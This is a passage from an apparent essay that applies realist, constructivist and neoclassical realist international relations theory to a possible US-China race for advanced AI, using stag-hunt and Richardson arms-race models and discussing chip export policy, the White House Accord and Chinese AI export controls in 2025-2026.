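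Another objection is that a single project would concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay from the research group Forethought, tentatively concludes that a single project would be bad overall, mainly for this reason. When there are several companies, they can expose one another's mistakes, staff who object to what their employer is doing can work elsewhere, and customers and governments can switch suppliers. A single project would remove these checks just as its technology became more powerful. It could even make the system less stable by Deutsch and Singer's definition, which includes the absence of a dominant state, while lowering the risk of an accident.

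The case for merging is also weaker if a government can restrain separate companies. In Gan's calculations, a common rule that delayed three companies by no more than a year would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. Reducing the number of companies from three to two would lower it only to 53 per cent. The comparison with a merger is rough, because Gan assumes that each company has the same computing power however many there are, whereas merged companies would combine theirs. But it suggests that Washington should try a common rule first, since the rule would preserve several companies and be easier to reverse. The White House Accord is not such a rule, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

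### From great powers to developers

Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention does not apply well to AI developers. A state has to direct its forces at particular enemies, and troops on one border cannot guard another. A company that builds a better model gets ahead of all its rivals at once, so it does not have to divide its effort among them. Most of the pressure on it comes from its closest rival. Ten developers that are two years behind may therefore put less pressure on it than one that is two months behind.

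The count of pairs is more useful for judging how hard an agreement would be to check. Five developers inspecting one another would need ten two-way arrangements, while a government could check them all with five inspections. Waltz made a related argument in his 1979 book, borrowing from the economics of markets with few firms. As the number of parties grows, bargaining becomes harder and so does detecting cheating. The argument was first made about companies, so it applies to AI companies at least as well as to states.

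Waltz's point about miscalculation also applies to AI, but the missile race suggests that secrecy can matter more than the number of competitors. Two governments that hide their best models may misjudge each other more badly than five companies that release theirs every few months. His concession about overreaction applies equally, since a government with a single rival is likely to treat every advance by that rival as a threat.

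The argument about allies depends much more on states having armies. A company cannot drag another into a war, as Austria-Hungary dragged Germany in 1914, and weaker companies cannot join forces to stop a leader from conquering them. Weaker companies can license one another's models or ask for regulation, but the law still protects a company that loses its market share.

AI may make great powers more dependent on their allies, whereas Waltz thought two great powers were safer partly because neither needed its allies very much. American AI developers rely on advanced chips from Taiwan, and Taiwanese chipmakers rely on machines from the Netherlands. A crisis over Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips as well as a friendly government, so the United States could not stand aside as easily as it did over Suez.

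Wohlforth's case for a single dominant power requires a lead too large for anyone to challenge. American companies are only months ahead of their Chinese rivals, so China can keep competing. An attempt to turn that lead into dominance would have to pass through the period when a rival has the strongest reason to act, as Fearon's commitment problem implies.

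## The constructivist reply: what anarchy leads to depends on beliefs

Realists agree that states with no government above them have to look after themselves. Constructivists disagree, arguing that what anarchy leads to depends on states' shared beliefs and identities. If they are right, anarchy and a powerful technology are not enough to cause an AI race, because the outcome also depends on what Americans and Chinese believe about each other.

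Alexander Wendt makes the best-known version of the argument in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992). He agrees with Waltz that the world is anarchic and that states often compete for power. But he thinks anarchy merely permits this competition, which results from how states have treated one another.

### Wendt's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Anarchy and the distribution of power do not determine whether two states are friends or enemies.
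2. A state's interests depend on how it sees itself and others, since it has reason to arm against an enemy but not against a friend.
3. States come to see one another as friends or enemies through their dealings with one another.
4. Self-help, in which each state treats its security as its own responsibility alone, is therefore a product of those dealings and not a feature of anarchy.
5. Once self-help exists, it rewards states that compete and punishes those that do not, so it tends to keep itself going.

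Wendt's most famous example supports the first step. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), he writes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. A theory that counts only weapons would imply the opposite. A realist could answer that Britain was an ally against the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union collapsed more than thirty years ago, and Americans still do not fear British missiles.

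Wendt explains the link between identity and interest with the example of a professor, who has an interest in publishing research only because of that role. Governments also have roles. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the former Soviet Union seemed unsure of their interests, because each had defined them in opposition to the other.

Wendt describes three ways states can regard one another's security. In a competitive system, each counts the other's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, each cares only about its own gains. In a cooperative system, each treats the security of all as a shared responsibility. Competitive and individualistic states both practise self-help, but individualistic states find it much easier to make agreements.

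### Two actors meet for the first time

To show that anarchy alone does not create enemies, Wendt imagines two actors, Ego and Alter, who meet for the first time. Each wants to survive, and neither wants conquest or glory. Ego makes a gesture, perhaps by advancing or by laying down its weapons. Alter guesses what the gesture means, partly by asking what Alter itself would have meant by the same act, and responds. Ego interprets the response and acts again. After many rounds, each has a fairly stable idea of what the other is like and how to treat it. If the early gestures were threatening, the two become enemies, and each has good evidence for its mistrust.

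Realists might advise both actors to assume the worst from the start, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that no society could exist if people always acted on the worst possibility. In his example, we would fight aliens who arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York. If a single ship arrived and its crew seemed to say that they came in peace, we would stay alert but probably try to reassure them, if only to avoid making a dangerous enemy.

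The thought experiment shows that fear does not follow logically from anarchy. But Wendt makes his case easier by leaving out ambition and domestic politics, and by assuming that both sides survive the first misunderstanding. According to Dale Copeland's review essay in *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), Wendt later conceded that groups nearly always favour their own members, so states that meet for the first time will probably behave selfishly. This still leaves a gap in Waltz's argument, because states can be selfish without being enemies.

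Waltz had also argued that one bad state can spoil an arrangement among good ones. Wendt agrees that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", but he thinks the damage depends on how the other states regarded one another before the predator appeared. States that already treated an attack on one as an attack on all can defeat the predator together and remain friends, while those that distrusted one another will struggle to form an alliance and may fall out once the danger has passed.

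### Three cultures of anarchy

Wendt developed the theory in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), where he describes three "cultures" that can exist under anarchy:

- In a Hobbesian culture, states see one another as enemies and accept no limits on violence. Wendt thinks this culture prevailed until the seventeenth century.
- In a Lockean culture, states are rivals. They may fight over their interests, but they do not try to eliminate one another. He dates this culture from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.
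- In a Kantian culture, states are friends, who settle disputes without force and defend one another. He finds it only recently, among democracies.

A state may follow the rules of its culture because others force it to, because it benefits from doing so, or because it believes the rules are right. The culture is most secure when states believe in its rules, since they will then follow them even when they could benefit from breaking them.

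The scheme easily accounts for the peace between democracies, which Waltz struggled to explain. It fits the dates less well, because the violent state deaths that Fazal counted all came after 1816, when Wendt's Lockean culture was already more than 150 years old. Wendt cites a finding by the sociologist David Strang that states which others recognised as sovereign survived better than unrecognised states. This suggests that recognition protected states, but it did not do so reliably until after 1945, when nuclear weapons had also made large wars more dangerous.

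### Weak evidence and uncertain intentions

John Mearsheimer objected in the 1990s that theories like Wendt's had little historical support. He argued that they did not explain why realist ideas had dominated for so long, or why other ideas should replace them. Supporters of these theories could point to few periods when states had not behaved as realists expect, mainly feudal Europe and the end of the Cold War. Feudal Europe was a doubtful example, because the political scientist Markus Fischer had found that medieval lords talked of Christian unity while fighting one another for power.

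Wendt answered that he was not predicting peace. Enemies also have shared expectations, so a war doesn't refute his theory, just as a period of peace doesn't refute realism. He added that realists have trouble explaining the ordinary peace between Norway and Sweden or between Nigeria and Benin, because a balance of military power can hardly account for it. Mearsheimer allowed that some states are friendly for historical or ideological reasons, and Wendt thought this conceded the main point.

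The examples of peace are a good reply, but a theory that fits both war and peace is hard to test from outcomes alone. A constructivist can say that states that fight shared a Hobbesian culture and that states that do not fight shared a Kantian one. To test the theory, researchers need evidence, such as internal papers or military plans, of what governments believed about each other before they acted.

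Copeland's harder objection is that a government can never be sure of another's intentions. An aggressive state has good reason to pretend to be friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly aims. Even a state that is sincere today may change after a revolution or an election. Copeland points out that constructivists should readily accept this, since they insist that identities can change. A prudent government therefore watches the balance of power even when it trusts its neighbours, in case one of them grows stronger and then turns hostile.

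Relations between the United States and Canada support both sides. In late 2024 Donald Trump began talking about making Canada the fifty-first state, and many Canadians came to see the United States as a threat. The balance of power had hardly changed, as Wendt would point out. But an election had altered the intentions of a trusted ally within months, which is what Copeland warns about.

Wendt's answer to such worries is that "possibility is not probability". He gives the example of walking to class, which he does even though he cannot be certain he will be safe. This argument is convincing when the danger is small or when there will be time to respond. It is less convincing for a technology that might give one state a permanent advantage, because a government that misjudged its rival could not correct the mistake. Copeland's objection therefore becomes stronger the more decisive officials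 expect a lead in AI to be.

### How the belief in an AI race took hold

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied a similar idea to AI in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished between the dangers of talking about a race, of a real race, and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make governments less willing to cooperate. It could also start a real race. They urged AI researchers to challenge this language and to present AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

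The language spread anyway, and Rendall and colleagues describe how the idea of a race with China took hold in the United States. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow "geopolitical rivals". A month later President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, first circulated in 2025. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2026 he and three colleagues examined how technology companies act as power brokers between the United States and China, and warned that a race would encourage secrecy. Rendall and colleagues add that some promoters of the story probably believe it, that others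 may be exaggerating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

However, the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. American companies may have an interest in describing China as a rival and still be right that it is one. Judging whether China is racing requires looking at what its government and companies do.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

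There is more evidence that China wants to use AI widely than that its government is trying to build superintelligence first. In August 2025 the Chinese government published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country yet has the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd if the state believed a small lead would decide everything.

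The openness is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that is behind can win users and reduce its rivals' profits by giving its models away, and it might stop if it took the lead. The lack of visible secrecy also proves little, because a well-hidden programme would leave few public signs, although very large data centres are hard to hide.

China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it did not make superintelligence the goal. Some Chinese company leaders have gone further. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company is aiming for AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. The American accusations of large-scale distillation also suggest that Chinese companies are determined to stay close to the leading AI companies.

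On the public evidence, some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while the Chinese government wants a strong AI industry but does not appear to have made superintelligence a national goal. The government's private aims could be different. Company ambitions are not the same as government policy, since American developers announced similar goals years before the US government took much interest in them.

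For an American official considering a slowdown, whether China would hold back if the United States did matters more than whether China is racing now. China might slow down too if it is mostly following American advances, but if it is determined to win, it would use the time to overtake. Its present behaviour fits both possibilities, because a country some months behind has to hurry in either case.

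Chinese officials have to make the same judgement about the United States, and they have more reason to worry. An American administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI, and Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues point to some contrary evidence, including a decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if it concludes that the Americans are racing.

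### How mistrust sustains itself

A stag hunt with numbers shows how a race could continue although both sides would prefer to stop. Suppose each state gets the following payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best for both states. Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* must be more than two-thirds.

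If each state puts the chance that the other will hold back at 60 per cent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to be suspicious. If both start at 70 per cent instead, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both hold back and get 4, and each has a reason to trust the other more. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead to opposite results.

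A state may race even when it trusts its rival's aims. American officials, for example, might be sure that China prefers mutual restraint but race anyway because they think China expects them to. The two sides can escape the race only if each trusts the other and believes that the other trusts it.

Officials' beliefs about the payoffs matter as well as their trust in the rival. If they thought racing alone was worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance from China would then not change their choice unless they also came to think that victory was worth less or that racing was more dangerous.

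Wendt would object that these payoffs are fixed. In his 1992 article he criticises game theorists for assuming that interaction changes what players expect but not what they want. His three kinds of relationship can be added to the example by letting each state care about the other's payoff. Suppose that competitive states subtract half of the rival's payoff from their own, individualistic states ignore it, and cooperative states add half of it:

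| Relationship | When restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|
| Competitive | Never |
| Individualistic | If the rival is more than 2/3 likely to hold back |
| Cooperative | If the rival is more than 1/3 likely to hold back |

The technology and the basic payoffs are the same in all three cases. Two competitive states race even if each is certain the other would hold back, because each would rather beat its rival than share a better result. Talk of winning and losing could therefore do more damage than false reports about China's plans. Better information can correct a false report, but it won't help much once officials care more about beating China than about the result for their own country.

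### Belief and the difficulty of change

The pressure to race can rest on belief and still be hard to change, a distinction people often miss. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, and the bank may fail even though its loans were sound. The run depends entirely on belief, but a single depositor who leaves their money in doesn't stop it and just loses the money.

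Some pressures rest on material facts that a government can change quickly. For example, Washington could ease much of China's shortage of advanced chips by granting export licences.

Wendt does not make this mistake, although the title of his 1992 article encourages it. He gives two reasons why a competitive system can resist change. States may suffer for departing from it, and governments have made commitments to voters and allies that depend on their existing roles. An American president who has promised to beat China at AI would be hurt politically by announcing a pause. In his reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt accepts that sometimes "social structures so constrain action that transformative strategies are impossible."

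### What could change the belief

Wendt's main example of successful change is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. By the 1980s many Soviet officials had lost faith in the doctrine that capitalist and socialist states were bound to be enemies. Gorbachev came to think that Soviet behaviour had helped keep the Cold War going. He withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and made larger military cuts than he asked of the West, so that Western governments would lose their excuse for distrusting him. Wendt stresses that such steps work only if the other side responds in kind.

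Gorbachev could take the risk partly because Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the country if the West took advantage, as Mearsheimer argued and Wendt agreed. The same protection could help with AI. If nuclear deterrence raised a state's payoff from 0 to 1 when it held back and its rival raced, holding back would be the better choice once the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too, rather than more than 67 per cent.

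How much a gesture changes a belief depends on how likely a dishonest rival is to make it too. Suppose American officials think China is 50 per cent likely to hold back, and China then invites inspectors into its largest data centres. If a restrained China would do this 80 per cent of the time and a racing China only 20 per cent, the officials' estimate should rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent, which is enough for restraint. If a racing China would do it 60 per cent of the time to deceive them, the estimate should rise only to 57 per cent, and the Americans would still race. A speech in favour of cooperation should change the estimate very little, because a racing China could easily give one too.

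Deep mistrust is much harder to overcome. At 50 per cent trust, a gesture has to be more than twice as likely to come from a restrained rival as from a racing one, but at 20 per cent it has to be more than eight times as likely.

Role-playing exercises suggest that deception would be a serious problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 43 games about an AI race, trust was hard to secure and deception was common, even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. The evidence comes from the recollections of three organisers, and players may lie more readily in a game than governments would in a treaty. But it supports Copeland's warning that cooperative behaviour can hide other aims.

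To answer Copeland's worry about future intentions, a gesture must also limit what a state could do later. When Gorbachev withdrew tanks from Eastern Europe, he made a surprise attack harder for any successor too. A pause in AI development is less reassuring because the developer keeps its chips and researchers and could start again within weeks. A state that gave up some of its computing power would reassure its rival more, but would also find it harder to catch up if the rival cheated.

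## The neoclassical realist reply: domestic politics filters outside pressure

Neoclassical realists hold that outside pressure sets the direction of a state's foreign policy, but leaders' perceptions and domestic politics determine how the state responds. They agree with Waltz that governments endanger themselves when they ignore the balance of power. They also study what governments believe, as Wendt does, but add that those beliefs can be wrong. In their view, the United States and China could face equal pressure to race for advanced AI and still move at different speeds, under different safety rules.

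Rose (1998) named neoclassical realism in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, a review of five books. He argues that the scope and ambition of a country's foreign policy depend first on its material power relative to other countries. That power affects policy indirectly, because officials have to perceive it and the state has to be able to use it, so Rose denies that there is a perfect "transmission belt" from power to policy. Policy tends to follow power over decades, but over a few years it may lag behind or go the wrong way. Outside pressure usually narrows the policies a government considers but doesn't determine which one it picks.

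Rose compares the school with three others, one of which explains foreign policy entirely by domestic politics:

| Theory | Outside pressure | Differences inside states |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic-politics theories | Unimportant | Decisive |
| Defensive realism | Explains some behaviour | Explain the rest, especially needless aggression |
| Offensive realism | Decisive | Unimportant |
| Neoclassical realism | Sets the direction, but is hard to read | Shape the response |

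Neoclassical realists also assume that states seek more influence as they grow stronger, while Waltz assumed only that they want to survive. Rose cites the historian Melvyn Leffler, who found that American fears of the Soviet Union after 1945 came partly from American strength. Officials worried less about an immediate attack than about future challenges to a world they now hoped to shape. A country that leads in AI may likewise worry about dangers that a weaker country lacks the means to consider.

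### The chain from pressure to policy

Early neoclassical realists mostly explained particular cases. Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell, in *Neoclassical realist theory of international politics* (2016), wanted a theory that would also explain international outcomes, such as whether great powers go to war. Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Neoclassical Realism at Theory's End*, list the four filters in their model:

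1. Leader images, meaning the beliefs of the few people who make foreign policy.
2. Strategic culture, meaning a country's shared assumptions about its role in the world and the use of force.
3. State-society relations, meaning how far the public and business support the government and give it what it asks for.
4. Domestic institutions, meaning the rules about who decides and who can block a decision.

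The filters affect how a government perceives a threat, what policy it chooses and whether it can carry it out. The policies of several states together produce an outcome, which changes the pressure on each of them, and the process starts again.

Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman, in *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy* (2009), use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate how domestic politics filters outside pressure. They think any American president would have responded with force against the Taliban and Al Qaeda in Afghanistan. To explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the attacks alone do not account for, they add the president's dominance over national security, the influence of neoconservatives in government and think tanks, and a widespread belief in spreading democracy.

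Ripsman and his co-authors expect domestic politics to matter less when a threat is large and clear, so that very different governments act alike, and more when the threat is distant or ambiguous. The AI race is ambiguous, since officials can't be sure how far a rival has got or whether a lead would be decisive. On this theory, domestic politics therefore plays a large role for now, but that role could shrink quickly if one country saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

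Governments often misjudge power even when they can count ships and soldiers. Aaron Friedberg studied how British officials responded to their country's relative decline around 1900. Different departments assessed different parts of the problem, and debates often centered on simple numbers that were familiar rather than appropriate. American officials who describe the lead over China in AI as a number of months may be making the same mistake, since the gap between two public chatbots is weak evidence of how the countries compare in chip supplies or secret military systems.

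Misjudgment can also make a state complacent. Rose cites Randall Schweller's argument that Stalin overestimated France and Britain in 1939. Stalin expected them to fight a long war with Germany that would exhaust all three, so he made a pact with Hitler. France fell in six weeks, which left the Soviet Union facing a much stronger Germany.

### Why states fail to respond

In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Schweller asked why states so often respond too weakly or too late to a dangerous rival, which he called underbalancing. He explained it by four domestic variables:

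- Elite consensus is agreement among leaders that a threat exists and on what to do about it.
- Elite cohesion is the absence of lasting divisions within the leadership.
- Social cohesion is the strength of the ties that hold a society together and make people accept its institutions.
- Government vulnerability is the risk that the government will lose power.

Elite consensus and cohesion determine whether a state is willing to act. Social cohesion and the government's hold on power determine whether it can ask people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and be patient. In the worst case, a divided society produces weak governments, weak governments encourage factions, and the factions cannot agree on which enemy matters most. Schweller's examples include France in the 1930s, where some conservatives feared the French left more than they feared Hitler.

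Schweller treats a weak response as a mistake, which makes sense if the danger is an invading army. But if the race itself is a large part of the danger, the divisions that keep a country from mobilising might protect it, though they could also keep it from passing safety rules.

A government that agrees on a threat still needs resources to respond to it. Fareed Zakaria distinguished national power, everything a country has, from state power, the part its government can use. By the late nineteenth century the United States was perhaps the richest country in the world, yet it passed up most chances to expand abroad. Presidents and secretaries of state wanted to expand, but they had a tiny bureaucracy and could not get men or money from the states. The country expanded in the 1890s, after the federal government had grown stronger.

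Jeffrey Taliaferro made this capacity central to a 2006 article on the "resource-extractive state". He expected a threatened state to copy its most successful rivals if it could extract enough resources from its society, and to struggle if it could not. A state with high capacity but little to fear could innovate for the long term. Capacity depends on institutions, nationalism and whether people think the state should direct the economy. This helps explain why Japan reformed faster than China after Western warships arrived.

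For AI, the resources are chips, electricity, land and skilled people, and private companies control most of them. The American government can block a chip sale far more easily than it can order a company to train a particular model. Its own expertise is also limited. Rendall and colleagues report that the mass dismissals of early 2025 removed most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety. Such losses make it harder for Washington to run a national project or supervise anyone else's.

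### When pressure changes the filter

In the account so far, outside pressure passes through domestic politics to shape policy. In *The Second Image Reversed* (1978), Peter Gourevitch argued that the outside world also shapes domestic politics. He reversed Waltz's second image by using war and trade to explain the internal makeup of states. One of his examples, taken from the German historian Otto Hintze, compares Prussia and Britain. Prussia had open borders and kept a large standing army, which strengthened the monarchy. Britain was protected by the sea and relied on its navy, which was of little use to the crown against Parliament.

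A neoclassical realist asks how a given set of institutions affects foreign policy, while Gourevitch asks where those institutions came from. Both approaches can apply to the same country at different times. American chip controls, for instance, strengthened the case of Chinese officials who wanted China to make its own chips, and those officials then had more influence over how China responded to the next round of controls.

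Gourevitch's argument suggests that domestic politics may not reliably slow a race, because the race may weaken domestic restraints. A public that fears a foreign rival may accept new data centres it would otherwise have opposed, and a legislature may give up powers it would otherwise have kept. Restraints that voters impose when they feel safe could therefore fail when they are most needed.

### Is it still realism?

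Critics object that neoclassical realism can explain any outcome by adding variables. They say it can cite power when a state balances against a threat and domestic politics when the state does not. "Is Anybody Still a Realist?", a 1999 article by Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik, argued that realists had rescued their theory by borrowing beliefs, institutions and domestic interests from its rivals.

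Kevin Narizny renewed the charge in 2017, and Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues debated it with him the following year. In that exchange, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman wrote that anarchy compels states to put security first, but that leaders about to lose power may temporarily trade some security for their position at home. Narizny asked what "about to lose power" could mean when a British government can fall at any time and American elections are never more than two years away, so that the exception could cover almost any decision. This is his best point, and it applies to AI, since an analyst could explain any decision on chip exports by referring to the next election.

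Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent made the opposite criticism, arguing that realists hardly need domestic variables. They found that between 1816 and 1990 great powers responded promptly to rivals' military buildups and innovations about 80 per cent of the time, which would leave domestic politics to explain only the remaining fifth. But prompt responses can still differ in size and in how careful they are. Narizny added that the finding does not explain what states want. The finding is a good reason to expect China and the United States to match each other's visible military uses of AI, but a weaker guide to how either will regulate its companies.

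Defenders reply that any school can use domestic politics in its explanations. Waltz said that structure constrains states without determining what they do. Rathbun infers that a realist should expect domestic politics and ideas to explain a state's mistakes, but he warns against using them merely to account for whatever structure leaves unexplained. Tudor Onea, writing with Meibauer and colleagues, distinguishes realism from liberalism by the order of events. In his version of neoclassical realism, leaders first study the situation abroad and choose a strategy, then bargain for support at home. In a liberal theory, powerful groups at home first decide what they want, and the government then pursues it abroad.

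Onea's distinction answers much of the criticism because it leads to a claim that evidence could contradict. Testing that claim requires records of who proposed what, and when. Messmer, reviewing the 2016 book, notes that Ripsman and his co-authors prefer case studies and process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews. Many of the documents on recent AI policy are still secret, so an account of 2025 and 2026 can show which explanations are plausible but seldom which one is right.

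### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Outside pressure on Washington stayed fairly steady in these two years, with Chinese companies some months behind, but American policy varied much more.

President Trump's statements about AI changed within weeks. The Associated Press reported on 14 September 2026 that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

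Public statements are poor evidence of what a leader believes, and these had different audiences. But they fit an objection in *The Nexus of Power, Culture, and Elite Interactions* (2025), which argues that neoclassical realists treat ideas as fixed even though interactions among elites keep changing them. A model that gave the president a single image of AI would miss the shift between September and November.

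The wider political culture changed less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bipartisan consensus that the United States must not lose the AI race to China. Republicans warn that regulation would slow the country down, and Democrats answer that well-designed rules can help innovation. Both therefore judge a safety rule partly by its effect on the race, so a rule that would slow American companies is hard to defend even if it is worth having.

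US chip policy shows how companies can affect a state's response to outside pressure. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent share.

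Nvidia argued that a ban would push Chinese developers towards its competitor Huawei. Anthropic, which buys chips, wanted tighter controls. Both companies appealed to the national interest, and each asked for the policy that suited its business. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Nvidia, however, stood to gain if the threat seemed smaller, and its lobbying probably helped to loosen the controls.

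Either domestic politics or outside pressure could explain the reversal between April and July. The balance of power can hardly have shifted in that time, which suggests domestic politics. But China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets that spring, and American officials linked the decision on chips to getting the magnets back, so Washington may have been responding to outside pressure. Applying Onea's test would require knowing whether officials had settled on a trade for magnets before Nvidia asked for its licences, and the public record is inconclusive.

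Voters resisted data centers for reasons that had little to do with China. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. This is a simple case of Taliaferro's problem of extraction, because the country has the land and water but local people can refuse to give them up. The votes don't make the models safer, and they probably raise costs and delay projects more than they limit AI, because a company can build in another county.

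Institutions help explain why the main federal safety measure was voluntary. Trump could sign the White House Accord with the six companies without a vote in Congress. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start before they know what to check for.

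The Accord could still make companies more careful, since an auditor may find problems that managers would rather not know about. But the agreement is voluntary, so a later president can drop it as quickly as the current president made it.

### China in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on China is thinner. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out, the Chinese government does not debate its rules in open hearings, so scholars must infer its intentions from public statements and successive drafts. They can see what the government did more easily than they can identify who argued against it.

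The Communist Party has more direct power over companies than Washington does. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. The next year they fined Alibaba, which Ma also co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan. By February 2025 the party wanted the industry's help, and Xi Jinping invited Ma and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek to a meeting of business leaders, where he encouraged private companies to grow.

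This power could speed up a race or slow it down. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks and discouraged companies from buying it. Many Chinese developers wanted the chips, which would have helped them catch up sooner. The government seems to have cared more about ending its dependence on American suppliers than about catching up quickly. A theory in which every state takes whatever helps it most in the short term would have predicted the opposite.

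Chinese safety rules also reflect domestic concerns. Since 2023, China has forbidden generative AI services offered to its public from producing content that threatens state power or social stability, and it has required many providers to submit their models for a security assessment. These rules can delay a release, so competition with the United States has not removed every constraint on Chinese developers. But the rules mainly protect the party, and a model that passes could still be dangerous in other ways. Desmaele's work on imitation helps explain such differences between states. She argues that states add what they copy from rivals to their existing institutions, so competition makes them more similar but not identical.

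On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, 2026, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*).

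Rivalry with the United States can explain why Beijing wants to keep some technology at home, but it explains the exemptions less easily. The exemptions suit Chinese companies, which have won users around the world by giving their models away. They also suit a government that wants other countries to depend on Chinese technology, so the draft alone does not show that the companies influenced it. The case for their influence will be stronger if the final list is narrower than the draft and the changes follow companies' complaints.

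### Filters that amplify pressure

Domestic politics can strengthen outside pressure as well as weaken it. Thomas Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* (1996) gives the best-known examples. In 1947 President Truman wanted Americans to pay for a long effort to contain the Soviet Union, and in 1958 Mao Zedong wanted huge sacrifices from the Chinese people to build up their country. Neither could easily win support for these plans. Christensen argues that both leaders used conflict between the United States and China to gain that support, although the conflict was not in either country's interest.

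The same could happen with AI. A president who wants money for power stations, chip factories or military modernisation may find it easier to win support by presenting them as part of a race with China. Even if the spending might be sensible and the race unnecessary, officials in Beijing would hear the speeches and could take them as a threat.

A model of arms races by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson can show how much the filters matter. Suppose each country puts 1 unit of effort into AI for its own reasons, plus some fraction of its rival's effort. If *a* is the American reaction and *b* the Chinese one, then

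American effort = 1 + *a* × Chinese effort

Chinese effort = 1 + *b* × American effort.

When *a* × *b* is less than 1, the two efforts settle at a steady level:

| American reaction (*a*) | Chinese reaction (*b*) | American effort | Chinese effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | No limit | No limit |

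If American politics changed so that the country added half a unit of effort for each unit its rival added, instead of nine-tenths, both countries' efforts would fall by about two-thirds or more, even if China's domestic politics stayed the same. A country that overreacts, adding 1.25 units for each unit its rival adds, need not cause an endless race as long as its rival reacts calmly.

The result depends on China's effort being mostly a reaction to America's. Suppose instead that China puts in 9 units for its own reasons, plus only a tenth of whatever effort America makes. With an American reaction of 0.9, both countries again settle at 10. If the American reaction then falls to 0.5, American effort drops to 5.8 but Chinese effort only to 9.6. Domestic restraint in the United States would slow American developers in either case, but it would slow Chinese developers substantially only if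 they are racing mainly because the Americans are.

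## Cooperation without a world government

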